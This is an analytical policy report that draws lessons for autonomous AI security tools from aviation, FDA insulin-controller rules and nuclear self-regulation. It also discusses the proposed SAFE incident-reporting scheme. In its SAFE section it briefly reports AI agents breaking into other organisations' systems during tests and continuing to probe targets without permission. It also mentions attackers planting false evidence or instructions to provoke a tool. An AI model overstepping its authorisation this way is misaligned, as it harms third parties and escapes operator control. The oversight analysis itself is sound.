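An attacker can make even a well-measured failure rate misleading. Suppose one combination of log entries makes a tool isolate the login server, and occurs naturally in one alert in 10 million. A test on a million ordinary alerts would miss it about 90 per cent of the time, but an attacker who found it could produce it every day.

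Matching the strictness of checks to the severity of a failure is useful even without the one-in-a-billion figure. The part of a security tool that needs the strictest checks could be small, such as a separate program that protects the last working login server. Engineers might be able to trace and test that program almost completely, even if they can't do this for the AI model that proposes actions. The model could then undergo less demanding tests.

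### Where EASA's AI levels stand

EASA is trying to fit learning systems into this framework with four levels of its own. At Level 0, AI gathers or analyses information without any link to decisions. At Level 1 it assists people, and at Level 2 it can make decisions or act automatically under human oversight. At Level 3 it works with limited or no human intervention in real time. EASA's Level 2 allows actions without prior approval and Zeltser's L2 does not, so borrowing aviation's level numbers would add to the confusion among scales for security tools.

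The levels are more developed as guidance than as law. EASA published its roadmap in May 2023 and guidance covering Levels 1 and 2 in March 2024. It says it already applies its earlier AI papers to certification projects through special conditions, which regulators also used for Airbus's unusual controls. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to EASA, these would apply to the aviation areas named in the Act and could later extend to others.

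In June 2026, EASA published a draft of its third concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations where the human user is elsewhere or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. In *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, Bailey (2025) reported that a second regulatory proposal would follow in 2026 to bring the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's summary for the September conference listed only the first proposal. Despite its long experience of certification, aviation did not yet have settled rules for AI that acts unsupervised.

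EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. An AI tool used by an aviation organisation may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool needs qualification to match the risk. By the same reasoning, a security tool should face stricter tests at higher autonomy levels. But clicking "approve" within a minute should not count as a full check. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, partly because people may trust the system too much. Experiments with security analysts also suggest this risk.

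Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European pilots' association ECA objects to "black box" systems, whose decisions people can't understand or trace. A security standard that barred such systems would exclude many agents built on large language models. Limiting these agents to actions that staff can easily reverse may be a better compromise, because security has many such actions and flying has few.

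### How NASA protects people who report mistakes

Aviation also learns from failures that its designers and regulators missed. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

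The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report safety incidents in confidence. The FAA funds it, but NASA runs it, because people are more willing to report a mistake to an agency that cannot punish them. For example, a pilot who misread an altitude and flew too high can send NASA a written account. NASA's analysts may phone the pilot for details. They then remove all identifying details from the account, return the part of the form with the pilot's name as proof of the report, and add the anonymous account to a public database.

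The pilot also gets some legal protection. The FAA may not use the report to punish the pilot, except for accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it may still record the violation but waives the penalty, provided that the pilot acted unintentionally, reported within ten days and has had no violation in the past five years. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* counts more than a million reports and no breach of a reporter's confidentiality. The protection, which TinyFish calls immunity, is a limited waiver by one regulator, and injured passengers can still sue.

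### SAFE's duties and missing protections

In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a reporting system for AI called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The alliance had launched on 27 July with about two dozen members and had more than 120 a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined, although SAFE followed incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

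The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as an example of voluntary, confidential reporting. SAFE would collect reports of incidents and near misses, look for controls that fail repeatedly and recommend improvements. It might also publish tests, detection rules and configurations for others to reuse. The tests and advice would help small vendors, but shared detection rules carry the monoculture risk.

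Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists the main duties in the draft. Members would have to report an AI system that gets into a third party's system without authorisation, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it lacks permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. A member would have to report an incident even if its agent thought it was in a simulation.

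Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

These deadlines would be a large change. The security company Manifold counted 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12 per cent named the exact model and version. Manifold could count only public incidents, so the full record may be worse.

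*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It treats these as separate design choices: who receives reports, whether reporting is compulsory, and whether reporters stay anonymous. SAFE differs from NASA's system on all three.

| | NASA's system | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals | Member organisations |
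| Duty to report | None | Members agree to report listed incidents and some near misses |
| Who receives reports | NASA, which cannot punish reporters | An exchange that no single vendor controls |
| Identity | NASA removes it before publication | Confidential first report, then a public one where appropriate |
| Legal protection | Limited waiver of FAA penalties | None |

SAFE also asks for much more evidence. Members would preserve the agent's prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an agent is like an aircraft's flight recorder. That comparison mixes two parts of aviation safety. NASA mainly collects people's written accounts, while flight recorders are used by accident investigators, who have their own legal framework. Under German law, for example, the sole purpose of the BFU's Überlingen investigation was to prevent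 future accidents, not to assign blame.

TinyFish quotes SAFE's draft as leaving the legal rights of regulators and affected parties intact, and points out that a plaintiff's lawyers could demand the records a member had preserved. That could give members a strong incentive to stay silent. Suppose a report would teach each of the other 119 members of a 120-member group a lesson worth $10,000, or $1.19 million in total. If reporting adds a 5 per cent chance of a $2 million lawsuit, it costs the reporting company $100,000 on average, and the company gains almost nothing because it already knows the lesson.

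Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that companies wanted to share. He may be right that security firms are used to exchanging information about attackers. Admitting that their own product caused the harm is harder, and support for a draft is weak evidence that members will do so. A legal safe harbour, which the alliance has no power to grant, could prevent the report from being used in court while leaving victims free to sue on other evidence.

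Protection matters most for near misses, which a company can usually keep secret. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), expects near misses to be the most valuable reports because an agent that probes a boundary and fails rarely makes the news. The law would not require companies to disclose many of these cases. LawAI notes that California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced AI models to report four kinds of incident, three of which involve actual harm.

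SAFE's draft has a more basic gap for AI security tools, because a hospital outage caused by a wrongful containment action might not be reportable under the categories Axios lists. A tool that wrongly isolates its own customer's server has not entered a third party's system, exposed confidential information or probed an outside target. The alliance could fix this by expanding the list to include wrongful actions that interrupt an essential service, and near misses in which a person stopped such an action.

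Even then, buyers could not learn from SAFE how often each tool makes mistakes. NASA's reports have the same weakness, because an increase can mean more mistakes or more willingness to report them. A vendor whose customers reported 40 wrongful isolations might have a better tool than one whose customers reported 10, if its tool had carried out ten times as many isolations. Vendors would also need to report their total number of containment actions. SAFE could still add that requirement, since the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed the proposal as a request for comments in September 2026.

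## How medical-device standards govern machines that treat patients without approval

Some medical devices measure a patient's condition and adjust the treatment themselves. Like security tools, they can do harm by acting wrongly or by waiting too long. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets them act alone if their makers can show what limits them and what happens when a part fails.

### How an insulin controller works

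People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose (sugar). Too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids, while too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low glucose, which can make a person lose consciousness. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor measures glucose, an algorithm calculates the dose and a pump delivers it.

Suppose a person's glucose is 220 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the target is 120, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. The person needs

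(220 − 120)/50 = 2 units

Insulin takes time to work. If the algorithm recalculated every five minutes without counting the insulin it had already given, it could order 2 units 12 times before glucose began to fall. The person would get 24 units in an hour, which could be fatal. The algorithm therefore has to account for insulin that has not yet taken effect.

A security tool can make a similar mistake. Alerts about a stolen account may keep arriving for minutes after the tool has disabled the account. If the tool treats each late alert as a sign that containment failed, it may isolate one machine after another.

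The algorithm also needs a safe response when the sensor fails. According to Innolitics, which publishes copies of FDA clearance documents, the Omnipod 5 delivers no more than the preprogrammed background insulin after 20 minutes without glucose readings. Continuing to adjust the dose without readings could cause an overdose, and stopping insulin completely could lead to ketoacidosis. A security tool that stops receiving logs could likewise keep its existing blocks but start no new isolations.

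Users of the Omnipod 5 insulin pump keep some control. They can temporarily reduce insulin for exercise, or turn off the algorithm and run the pump manually, according to an FDA clearance document (2025). The pump is also a "hybrid" system, which generally means that users still have to enter their meals.

### The evidence from trials

The review *New closed-loop insulin systems* summarises the main trial of Control-IQ, an algorithm from Tandem Diabetes Care. In the trial, published in 2019, Brown and colleagues randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 or over to use either Control-IQ or a sensor and pump without it for six months.

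The Control-IQ group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61 to 71 per cent, a gain of 2 hours and 24 minutes a day, while the other group's stayed at 59 per cent. Control-IQ users also spent less time with low glucose than the other group. All participants completed the trial.

Because both groups had a sensor and a pump, the trial came close to isolating the effect of automatic dosing. A similar trial of a security tool would give two groups of companies the same product and let it act without human approval in only one group.

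Later studies found mostly similar results. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combines seven randomised trials and finds an average gain of 11.75 percentage points, but no clear reduction in low glucose during the day. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* reports a gain of more than 10 points among over 9,000 users, but its data came from Tandem's own database and included only people who had used the system for 12 consecutive months.

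Small trials provide little evidence about rare harms. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* describes a 13-week trial in 102 young children. There were two episodes of severe hypoglycaemia among the 68 who used Control-IQ and one among the other 34, the same rate. The Control-IQ group also had one case of ketoacidosis. These numbers are too small to show which treatment was safer, but the researchers did count harms in both groups.

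### What the FDA requires of insulin controllers

Tandem applied to the FDA in July 2019, and the agency authorised the Control-IQ controller that December. New types of device normally start in class III, which requires the most demanding approval, but the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) puts these controllers in class II if they meet "special controls" written for them. Another maker can then use a simpler review by showing that its product meets the same controls and is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

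None of the controls requires a person to approve each dose. The regulation defines the device as one that calculates doses automatically and commands a pump to deliver them. If a controller recalculated every five minutes, someone would have to make 288 approval decisions a day, many of them while the user was asleep.

| Subject | What the special controls require | A possible equivalent for a security tool |
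|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Clinical data from the kinds of people who will use the device | Results from the kinds of network the tool will protect |
| Use by people | A study showing that intended users can operate it safely | A test with analysts like those who will supervise it |
| Lost connections | Safe treatment during and after the interruption | A safe response when logs or commands stop arriving |
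| Connected products | Normally only glucose monitors and pumps that the FDA has cleared for this use | Only data sources and control software that meet stated requirements |
| Records | A log of commands, confirmations, faults, alarms and lost connections | A log of actions, their results, faults and approvals |
| Warnings | A warning against use in children, except where evidence shows it is safe | A warning against use in hospitals until the vendor has tested it there |

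The maker must also agree with the makers of the sensor and pump on who handles complaints and investigates failures. Security vendors need a similar agreement, because one company's detector may trigger another company's software to disable an account.

The FDA accepted some risk of error, and MobiHealthNews quotes it as acknowledging that wrong calculations and delayed insulin could still occur. But manual control was not safe either, since participants' glucose was outside the target range about 40 per cent of the time at the start of Brown's trial.

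The same regulation covers products with different amounts of authority. The FDA's *Product Classification* has a separate entry for controllers that can only suspend and resume insulin. A security standard could similarly separate tools that can only block a connection from tools that can isolate servers, and require more evidence for the second group.

### Limits, fallbacks and alarms

Other devices, including some ventilators and anaesthesia machines, also adjust treatment automatically. The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 covers how makers develop and test the controllers in all of them. According to iTeh Standards' *Medical electrical equipment* (2008), it applies to several kinds of controller, including neural networks. Its clauses cover alarms, logs, fallback, disturbances and testing without prescribing one design.

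That may help explain why the standard has lasted. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020) combines the first edition, from 2007, with only two amendments. The committee recommends that countries wait at least three years after publication before adopting the text, to give manufacturers time to adapt. But security vendors may replace their AI models several times in that period, so a standard for them would have to avoid requirements tied to a particular model.

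*Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), a non-binding FDA guidance document, recommends that makers follow the IEC standard or an equivalent method. Under the guidance, makers should look for hazards in the patient, the device and the way people use it, including the tendency to trust automation too much. They should then consider limits on the dose, the total dose over time and how quickly the dose can change.

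Some limits can be the same for everyone. The FDA gives the example of a machine that mixes oxygen with anaesthetic gas, which should never deliver less than 21 per cent oxygen, about the level in ordinary air. Other limits depend on the drug or the patient. Security has a few rules of the first kind, such as a ban on deleting backups without approval. A cap on how many computers a tool may isolate is closer to the second kind, because the safe number depends on the size of the company.

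When a fault triggers a fallback that relies on a person, the FDA wants makers to allow for that person's reaction time and to verify that users can do what the fallback requires. It also wants the device to show why it changed mode and how much treatment it has already given. An engineer called in to take over from a security tool needs the same kind of information, including which accounts the tool has already disabled.

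An automatic controller can also hide a worsening problem. Suppose a patient's blood pressure keeps falling, and a device compensates by giving more and more of a drug. The pressure looks normal, so the usual alarm doesn't sound while the patient gets sicker. The FDA therefore advises makers to show how much treatment the device is delivering, with alarms where necessary. A security tool could have the same problem if it disabled one stolen account after another while the attacker kept creating new accounts from a server. Each time, the tool would seem to have contained the attack, so it should also raise an alarm when it has to act unusually often.

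### Approving software changes in advance

A medical-device maker normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. These reviews slow down makers that want to keep improving their AI software. Under a law passed in 2022, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker states in advance which changes it will make and how it will test them. The maker can then make those changes without another review, as long as it follows the plan.

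The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan include a description of the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain software that reads X-rays so that it works with a new scanner. The company would have to set the pass marks before retraining, so that it could not lower them after seeing a bad result.

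The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance also recommends that the test data be independent, generally coming from different sites than the data used to build the model. Otherwise, software might do well on the test only because it had learned patterns specific to a few hospitals.

A predetermined change control plan can cover only some of the changes a device maker might want to make. The law firm King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* quotes FDA draft guidance for devices in general as allowing "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". By that test, a plan that allowed the use of any future AI model would be far too broad.

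### A change plan for a security tool

Suppose the vendor of the tool in the 2 a.m. case wants to replace its AI model with a newer one. A plan based on the FDA's approach might contain:

1. **The change.** The vendor names the new model and its version. The tool can still isolate laptops and disable ordinary accounts alone, and it still needs approval for servers.
2. **The test cases.** Both models judge the same past alerts, from customers whose data the vendor did not use to build or adjust the tool. Some cases contain false evidence or instructions planted by an attacker.
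3. **The pass marks.** The vendor sets the highest acceptable rates of wrongful actions and missed attacks before the test. It reports hospitals, factories and offices separately, so that good results in offices cannot hide bad ones in hospitals.
4. **A trial without authority.** For two weeks the new model judges live alerts, but the old one still controls the tool.
5. **The release.** The new model goes to 1 per cent of customers first. The vendor keeps the old model ready and states which results would make it switch back.
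6. **Notice to customers.** The vendor announces the change beforehand and warns customers if the new model does not work as planned.
7. **The impact assessment.** The vendor explains what should improve and what could get worse. A model that acts sooner might stop more attacks but also be easier to provoke with false evidence.

The test would need many cases. Suppose the old model wrongly contains 1 per cent of harmless machines and the new one 1.5 per cent. With 1,000 harmless cases, the vendor would expect about 10 mistakes from the old model and 15 from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the vendor would need about 7,700 cases for each model. Testing both models on the same cases could reduce that number.

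The vendor should also compare each new model with the version that an assessor originally examined. Five updates that each added 0.2 percentage points to a 1 per cent error rate would double it, even though each version looked almost as good as the one before. In a related safeguard, the FDA requires a maker that wants to show its device is equivalent to a rival's to compare it with the version that existed before any changes under the rival's plan.

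The plan would not cover letting the tool isolate servers on its own. As in aviation, a more dangerous action would need a new, stricter assessment.

Many security vendors rent their AI models from other companies, which could change a model without telling the vendor. The FDA advises device makers to have a process for detecting changes to outside components and checking that the device still meets its specifications. A security vendor could ask its supplier to keep the model version fixed until the vendor has finished its tests.

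The plan might still be too slow during a new attack. A standard could allow faster release of detection rules that only raise alerts, while still requiring the full tests for changes that affect containment. A rule that both raises alerts and affects containment would have to start in alert-only mode.

### Where bodies and networks differ

A trial in 168 people can support broader conclusions than a trial at 168 companies because human bodies are more alike than computer networks are. People differ in how strongly they respond to insulin, and one person's response can change during the day, but insulin lowers glucose in all of them. Isolating a server, by contrast, might have almost no effect at one company and stop production at another.

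An insulin controller also gets clearer feedback than a security tool. Sensor readings show whether glucose fell after a dose, while isolating a laptop may never reveal what the attacker would have done next. Diabetes also doesn't change its behaviour to defeat the algorithm, as an attacker can, although someone could hack the controller and the FDA requires protection against this.

Medical trials also measure harm much more carefully than most security teams do. The Control-IQ trials recorded dangerous glucose levels, whereas few teams in Bromiley's survey tracked even their AI's false-positive rate, which does not measure the damage each mistake caused.

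Companies could collect better evidence together. If 168 companies each saw 20 containment actions a year, a six-month trial would cover 1,680. If 1 per cent were wrongful, the trial would include about 17 errors, enough for a rough estimate of the overall error rate. But it would probably miss a rare disaster, such as a tool isolating every login server. The FDA has the same problem with rare injuries, so it can use special controls to require makers to keep collecting data after a device goes on sale.

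### Hospitals differ too

Medicine has common standards for devices even though patients and settings vary, and similar variation among customers is the main argument for letting each one set its own limits on AI security tools. A ventilator may treat a newborn in intensive care or an adult in an ambulance, with different staff and risks. The FDA recognises that the precautions needed depend on the patients, the setting and how staff work, so it asks the maker to identify where the device will be used, study the normal and worst conditions there, and choose limits and fallbacks to match.

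A security vendor could do the same for hospitals, factories and offices. The standard would require evidence for each setting but allow different confidence thresholds. Small vendors might struggle to pay for so many tests, though they could start with one type of customer and add others later.

This flexibility depends on someone checking the maker's choices. The special controls repeatedly call for measures that are "appropriate, as determined by FDA", so a company cannot just declare its fallback good enough. If a security standard used similar wording without an independent reviewer, each vendor would decide for itself what was appropriate.

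## What nuclear power shows about operator time and industry self-policing

Reactor designers must decide how much time operators need before a design can rely on them to act. Anyone writing a rule that makes a security tool wait for approval faces the same question. American reactor owners have inspected one another since soon after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and their experience helps show whether security vendors could police themselves.

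### Thirty minutes without human help

In Britain, a reactor's safety systems should cope with a fault for about 30 minutes before anyone has to act. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the national regulator, set this principle and explains it to inspectors in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). If a fault could become dangerous sooner than that, the safety system should start automatically. It must also have enough capacity to run without help early in the accident. A cooling system, for example, needs enough water to last through that period.

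The 30 minutes begin when control room staff learn that the plant needs protection. Operators use this time to notice the problem, watch how it develops, work out the cause and plan a response. ONR based the figure on its view that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms at once. It did not get the figure by measuring how long the operators' tasks take.

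Operators can start a safety system early or step in if it fails, but they should not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the emergency cooling started automatically, but operators misread the plant's condition and cut back the water, and part of the core melted.

ONR accepts shorter times for simple tasks. A crane driver can respond to an alarm quickly because he or she is already at the controls, few things can go wrong and the right response is always to stop. A SOC analyst already working on a case who only has to decide whether to isolate one laptop is in a similar position. An engineer who wakes at 2 a.m. to a request about a domain controller needs more time, because the case is unfamiliar and the wrong answer could stop the whole company.

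### The American minutes

The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, has tried to be more precise in its standard ANSI/ANS-58.8. The 1984 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*, set time tests for whether a designer could leave an action to an operator or had to automate it. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the times, in minutes, from the 1994 edition, which allows more time for rarer events.

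| Expected frequency at one reactor | Time to diagnose | Time to act | Total for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 minutes | 1 minute, plus 1 per step | 7 minutes |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 minutes | 3 minutes, plus 1 per step | 14 minutes |
| Once in 100 to 1 million years | 20 minutes | 5 minutes, plus 1 per step | 26 minutes |

Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean engineering company, consider a flat 30 minutes too cautious for the more common events. They give the example of a break in a pipe that carries water out of the reactor's cooling system. Safety studies for several Korean plants assumed that operators would stop the leak after 30 minutes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had accepted 10 minutes for the American design on which those plants were modelled.

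The evidence for the times in the American standard is disputed. Lee and colleagues say the times come from simulator measurements and that the NRC accepts the standard. But the NRC's advisers had opposed using it to decide which actions plants must automate, because they could not review its technical basis. They repeated the concern in *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). The standard's current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers methods for calculating and validating the time that actions need.

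The NRC never required plants to automate more of these actions. In a 1982 assessment, NRC staff assumed that automatic controls would fail once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators would fail once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. The staff estimated that automation would cost $72 million. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, the agency eventually closed the issue because better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

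Those assumed rates explain much of the preference for automatic protection, since they make the machine 100 times as reliable as a stressed person. No one has recorded a similar advantage for AI security tools. Microsoft's figure of 99 per cent precision covers wrongful actions, while the NRC's rate covers controls that fail to work when needed. A security vendor would have to show that its tool is more reliable than a hurried analyst before it could make the same argument for automation.

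### Automatic does not mean autonomous

Reactor protection is also much simpler than an AI agent. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) distinguish automation from autonomy in their joint paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). Automation follows rules written in advance, while autonomy lets a system respond to situations nobody programmed it for. A reactor protection system is automatic because it acts when a measurement, such as pressure, passes a fixed limit. Operators can memorise its logic and usually notice when it malfunctions.

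The nuclear example therefore supports letting a playbook act immediately more than it supports letting an agent do so. In the 2 a.m. case, a fixed rule could make the first, narrower block, while an agent investigates and a person decides about the server.

The ban on cancelling automatic protection is a poor fit for security. A reactor's designers know in advance that its safe condition is to be shut down and cooled. A hospital's network has no equivalent, because patients may depend on it while it is under attack. An attacker can also plant evidence to set off a security tool, whereas a reactor's protection system responds to measurements, such as water pressure, that no adversary is manipulating. Staff therefore need to be able to reverse what the tool does.

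Security could borrow ONR's method of comparing the time available with the time people need. Suppose a company finds that an attacker would need 30 minutes after the first alert to reach its login server, and that isolation takes two minutes to work. Staff then have 28 minutes to decide. If they answer 95 per cent of practice requests within 12 minutes by day but within 40 minutes at night, requiring approval before isolation is reasonable during the day. At night the company would need either an automatic first step or someone on duty.

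### How reactor owners inspect one another

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter government rules. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill later studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling.

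At the time of that study, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more writing the report. At the plant, they watched staff handle simulated emergencies. INPO discouraged checklists because it did not want plants just to tick boxes.

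INPO gives each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and shows them every site's grade. About 40 per cent of sites get a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent get a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose site gets a 4 has to explain it on the spot. A 5 means the plant must shut down, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment" (Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). Owners also have a financial reason to seek good grades, because the mutual company that insures them against damage at their own sites can see the grades and charges less for plants with the best ones. An owner that left INPO would have to show the insurer an equivalent form of oversight, and none has tried.

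The public does not see the grades. INPO at first sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, but the inspectors wrote so tactfully that the reports hid the problems. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner, and its chief executive, James Ellis, says discussions became more candid. A similar scheme for security vendors might make their tools safer, but it would not help a hospital choose one.

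INPO had little power at first. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged it during its first five years, and senior executives then gave it more authority. Its hardest test was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where inspectors reported serious problems from 1984, including staff asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little about these problems, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. In 1988, a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several of the company's top managers lost their jobs.

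### Why the companies cooperated

The standard explanation comes from *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994). The title echoes Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, who told his peers that each reactor owner was "a hostage of every other licensee". Another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor, so each company had a stake in how safely its weakest competitor ran its reactors. The blogger Jack Devanney adds that owners also had a financial reason, because federal law had in effect made them insure one another against accidents.

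Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation". Managers came to share a view of what a responsible operator does, and they cared what their peers thought of them. This part of the explanation is harder to test than the financial one, but it is consistent with the private meeting, where a poor grade embarrasses an executive before it costs the company any money.

### What improved, and what else could explain it

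American reactors became more reliable. Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell faster after Three Mile Island than before it. The plants with the highest risk improved most, as one would expect if the industry was concentrating on its weakest members. American reactors' output rose from less than half of their maximum in the early 1970s to almost 91 per cent in 2010. INPO's own index of safety and performance nearly doubled between 1995 and 2004.

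However, INPO was not the only change:

- The NRC tightened its oversight after the same accident.
- A shared research institute developed common safety guidelines.
- Some states began to pay owners more when their reactors ran more of the time.
- Ownership became concentrated, and the number of companies operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to 25.
- New wholesale electricity markets rewarded plants that stayed in operation.

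The mergers and new markets cannot explain much of the improvement in the 1996 study, because most of them came later. The NRC's reforms are a more serious rival explanation, because they began at about the same time as INPO. Every reactor owner joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members. INPO probably helped, as Peach Bottom suggests, but nobody can say how much of the improvement it caused.

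The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants with too little rigour and has asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

### Whether security vendors are hostages of each other

Several conditions made it easier for reactor owners to police themselves, and few of them hold for AI security tools.

| Condition | American nuclear power | AI security tools |
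|---|---|---|
| Few companies to inspect | 26 in 2010 | Many vendors, and far more customers |
| A regulator behind the inspectors | The NRC can shut a reactor | No US agency licenses the tools |
| One failure hurts everyone | The public may reject all reactors | Customers can move to a rival |
| Limited competition | Regulated prices when INPO began | Vendors compete for the same customers |
| Stable technology | Fixed sites and a small number of designs | Models and detection rules change often |
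| A shared financial penalty | One mutual insurer uses the grades | Vendors have no common insurer |

The most important difference is how a failure affects competitors. If inspections lowered the yearly chance of a reactor accident by one percentage point, and an accident would cost each other owner $400 million, the inspections would be worth $4 million a year to each of them. INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million averaged $3.8 million per company, so paying for it would make sense. If a security vendor's failure instead sent $20 million of business to a rival, the same reduction in risk would cost that rival $200,000 a year.

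Customers can leave a careless vendor for its rivals, so publishing error rates might work, but self-policing is harder. INPO relied on the fact that one nuclear company's carelessness would hurt its rivals too.

Some failures could still hurt the whole security industry. If one tool shut down every hospital in a city, customers elsewhere might switch off automatic containment in all products. One company's mistake can also create work for its rivals, as when Microsoft introduced new requirements for security vendors after the CrowdStrike outage. Vendors therefore have more reason to cooperate to prevent rare, spectacular failures than to prevent everyday wrongful actions.

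The lack of a regulator may matter nearly as much. INPO could criticise Peach Bottom, but only the NRC had the legal power to close it. The oil spill commission gives two examples of self-policing without that backing. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". Electricity companies managed toxic coal ash under their own voluntary plan while the federal environmental regulator held off regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

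Direct competition also makes inspection awkward. A CrowdStrike engineer on a team inspecting a rival would see how the rival detects attacks, so the rival might refuse the inspection or hide information. Oil companies also worried about revealing trade secrets, and feared that cooperating on safety might break antitrust law. Competition can also tempt companies to take risks, even in nuclear power. Taylor and Wolak note that electricity prices in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in 2011, while a reactor cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to run. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn almost $3 million an hour above its running costs, which gives its owner a strong reason to delay a safety shutdown.

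The number of companies is less of an obstacle than it looks. According to Rees, reactor owners behaved like separate "islands" until the Three Mile Island accident pushed them together. A security scheme could also start with the few vendors whose tools can isolate machines at thousands of customers. INPO visits the companies that run reactors, but vendors' customers run the security tools, so a security scheme would have to inspect something else, such as how vendors test their detectors and release updates. The McAfee and CrowdStrike failures began there. Inspections would need to take place more than once every two years.

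The oil spill commission added that the American Petroleum Institute should not police drilling, because it also lobbies for the industry. INPO, by contrast, works only on safety. The current security alliances would find it hard to separate safety from their members' business interests, since those members sell products that the alliances' designs call for.

### What nuclear regulators say about AI

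Nuclear regulators have begun to apply their methods to AI, but they have written few rules for it. In a 2022 draft plan, the NRC set out four levels of autonomy, from Level 1, where people make the decisions, to Level 4, where the machine makes them alone. Under the draft, higher levels may need closer scrutiny, according to Nextgov's *Regulatory Agency Issues First Document Addressing AI in Nuclear Operations* (2022). The joint paper with Canada and Britain calls the four stages insight, collaboration, operation and full autonomy. At the collaboration stage (Level 2), AI only supports a person's decision, whereas a Level 2 system in European aviation can act on its own under supervision.

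The joint paper combines autonomy with the harm a failure could do, which gives four regions. Security tools would fit into them like this:

| | A person can check the output first | The AI acts with little or no time for a check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure would do little harm | Region 1: drafts an incident report | Region 2: isolates an ordinary laptop |
| Failure could do serious harm | Region 3: proposes isolating a domain controller | Region 4: isolates a domain controller alone |

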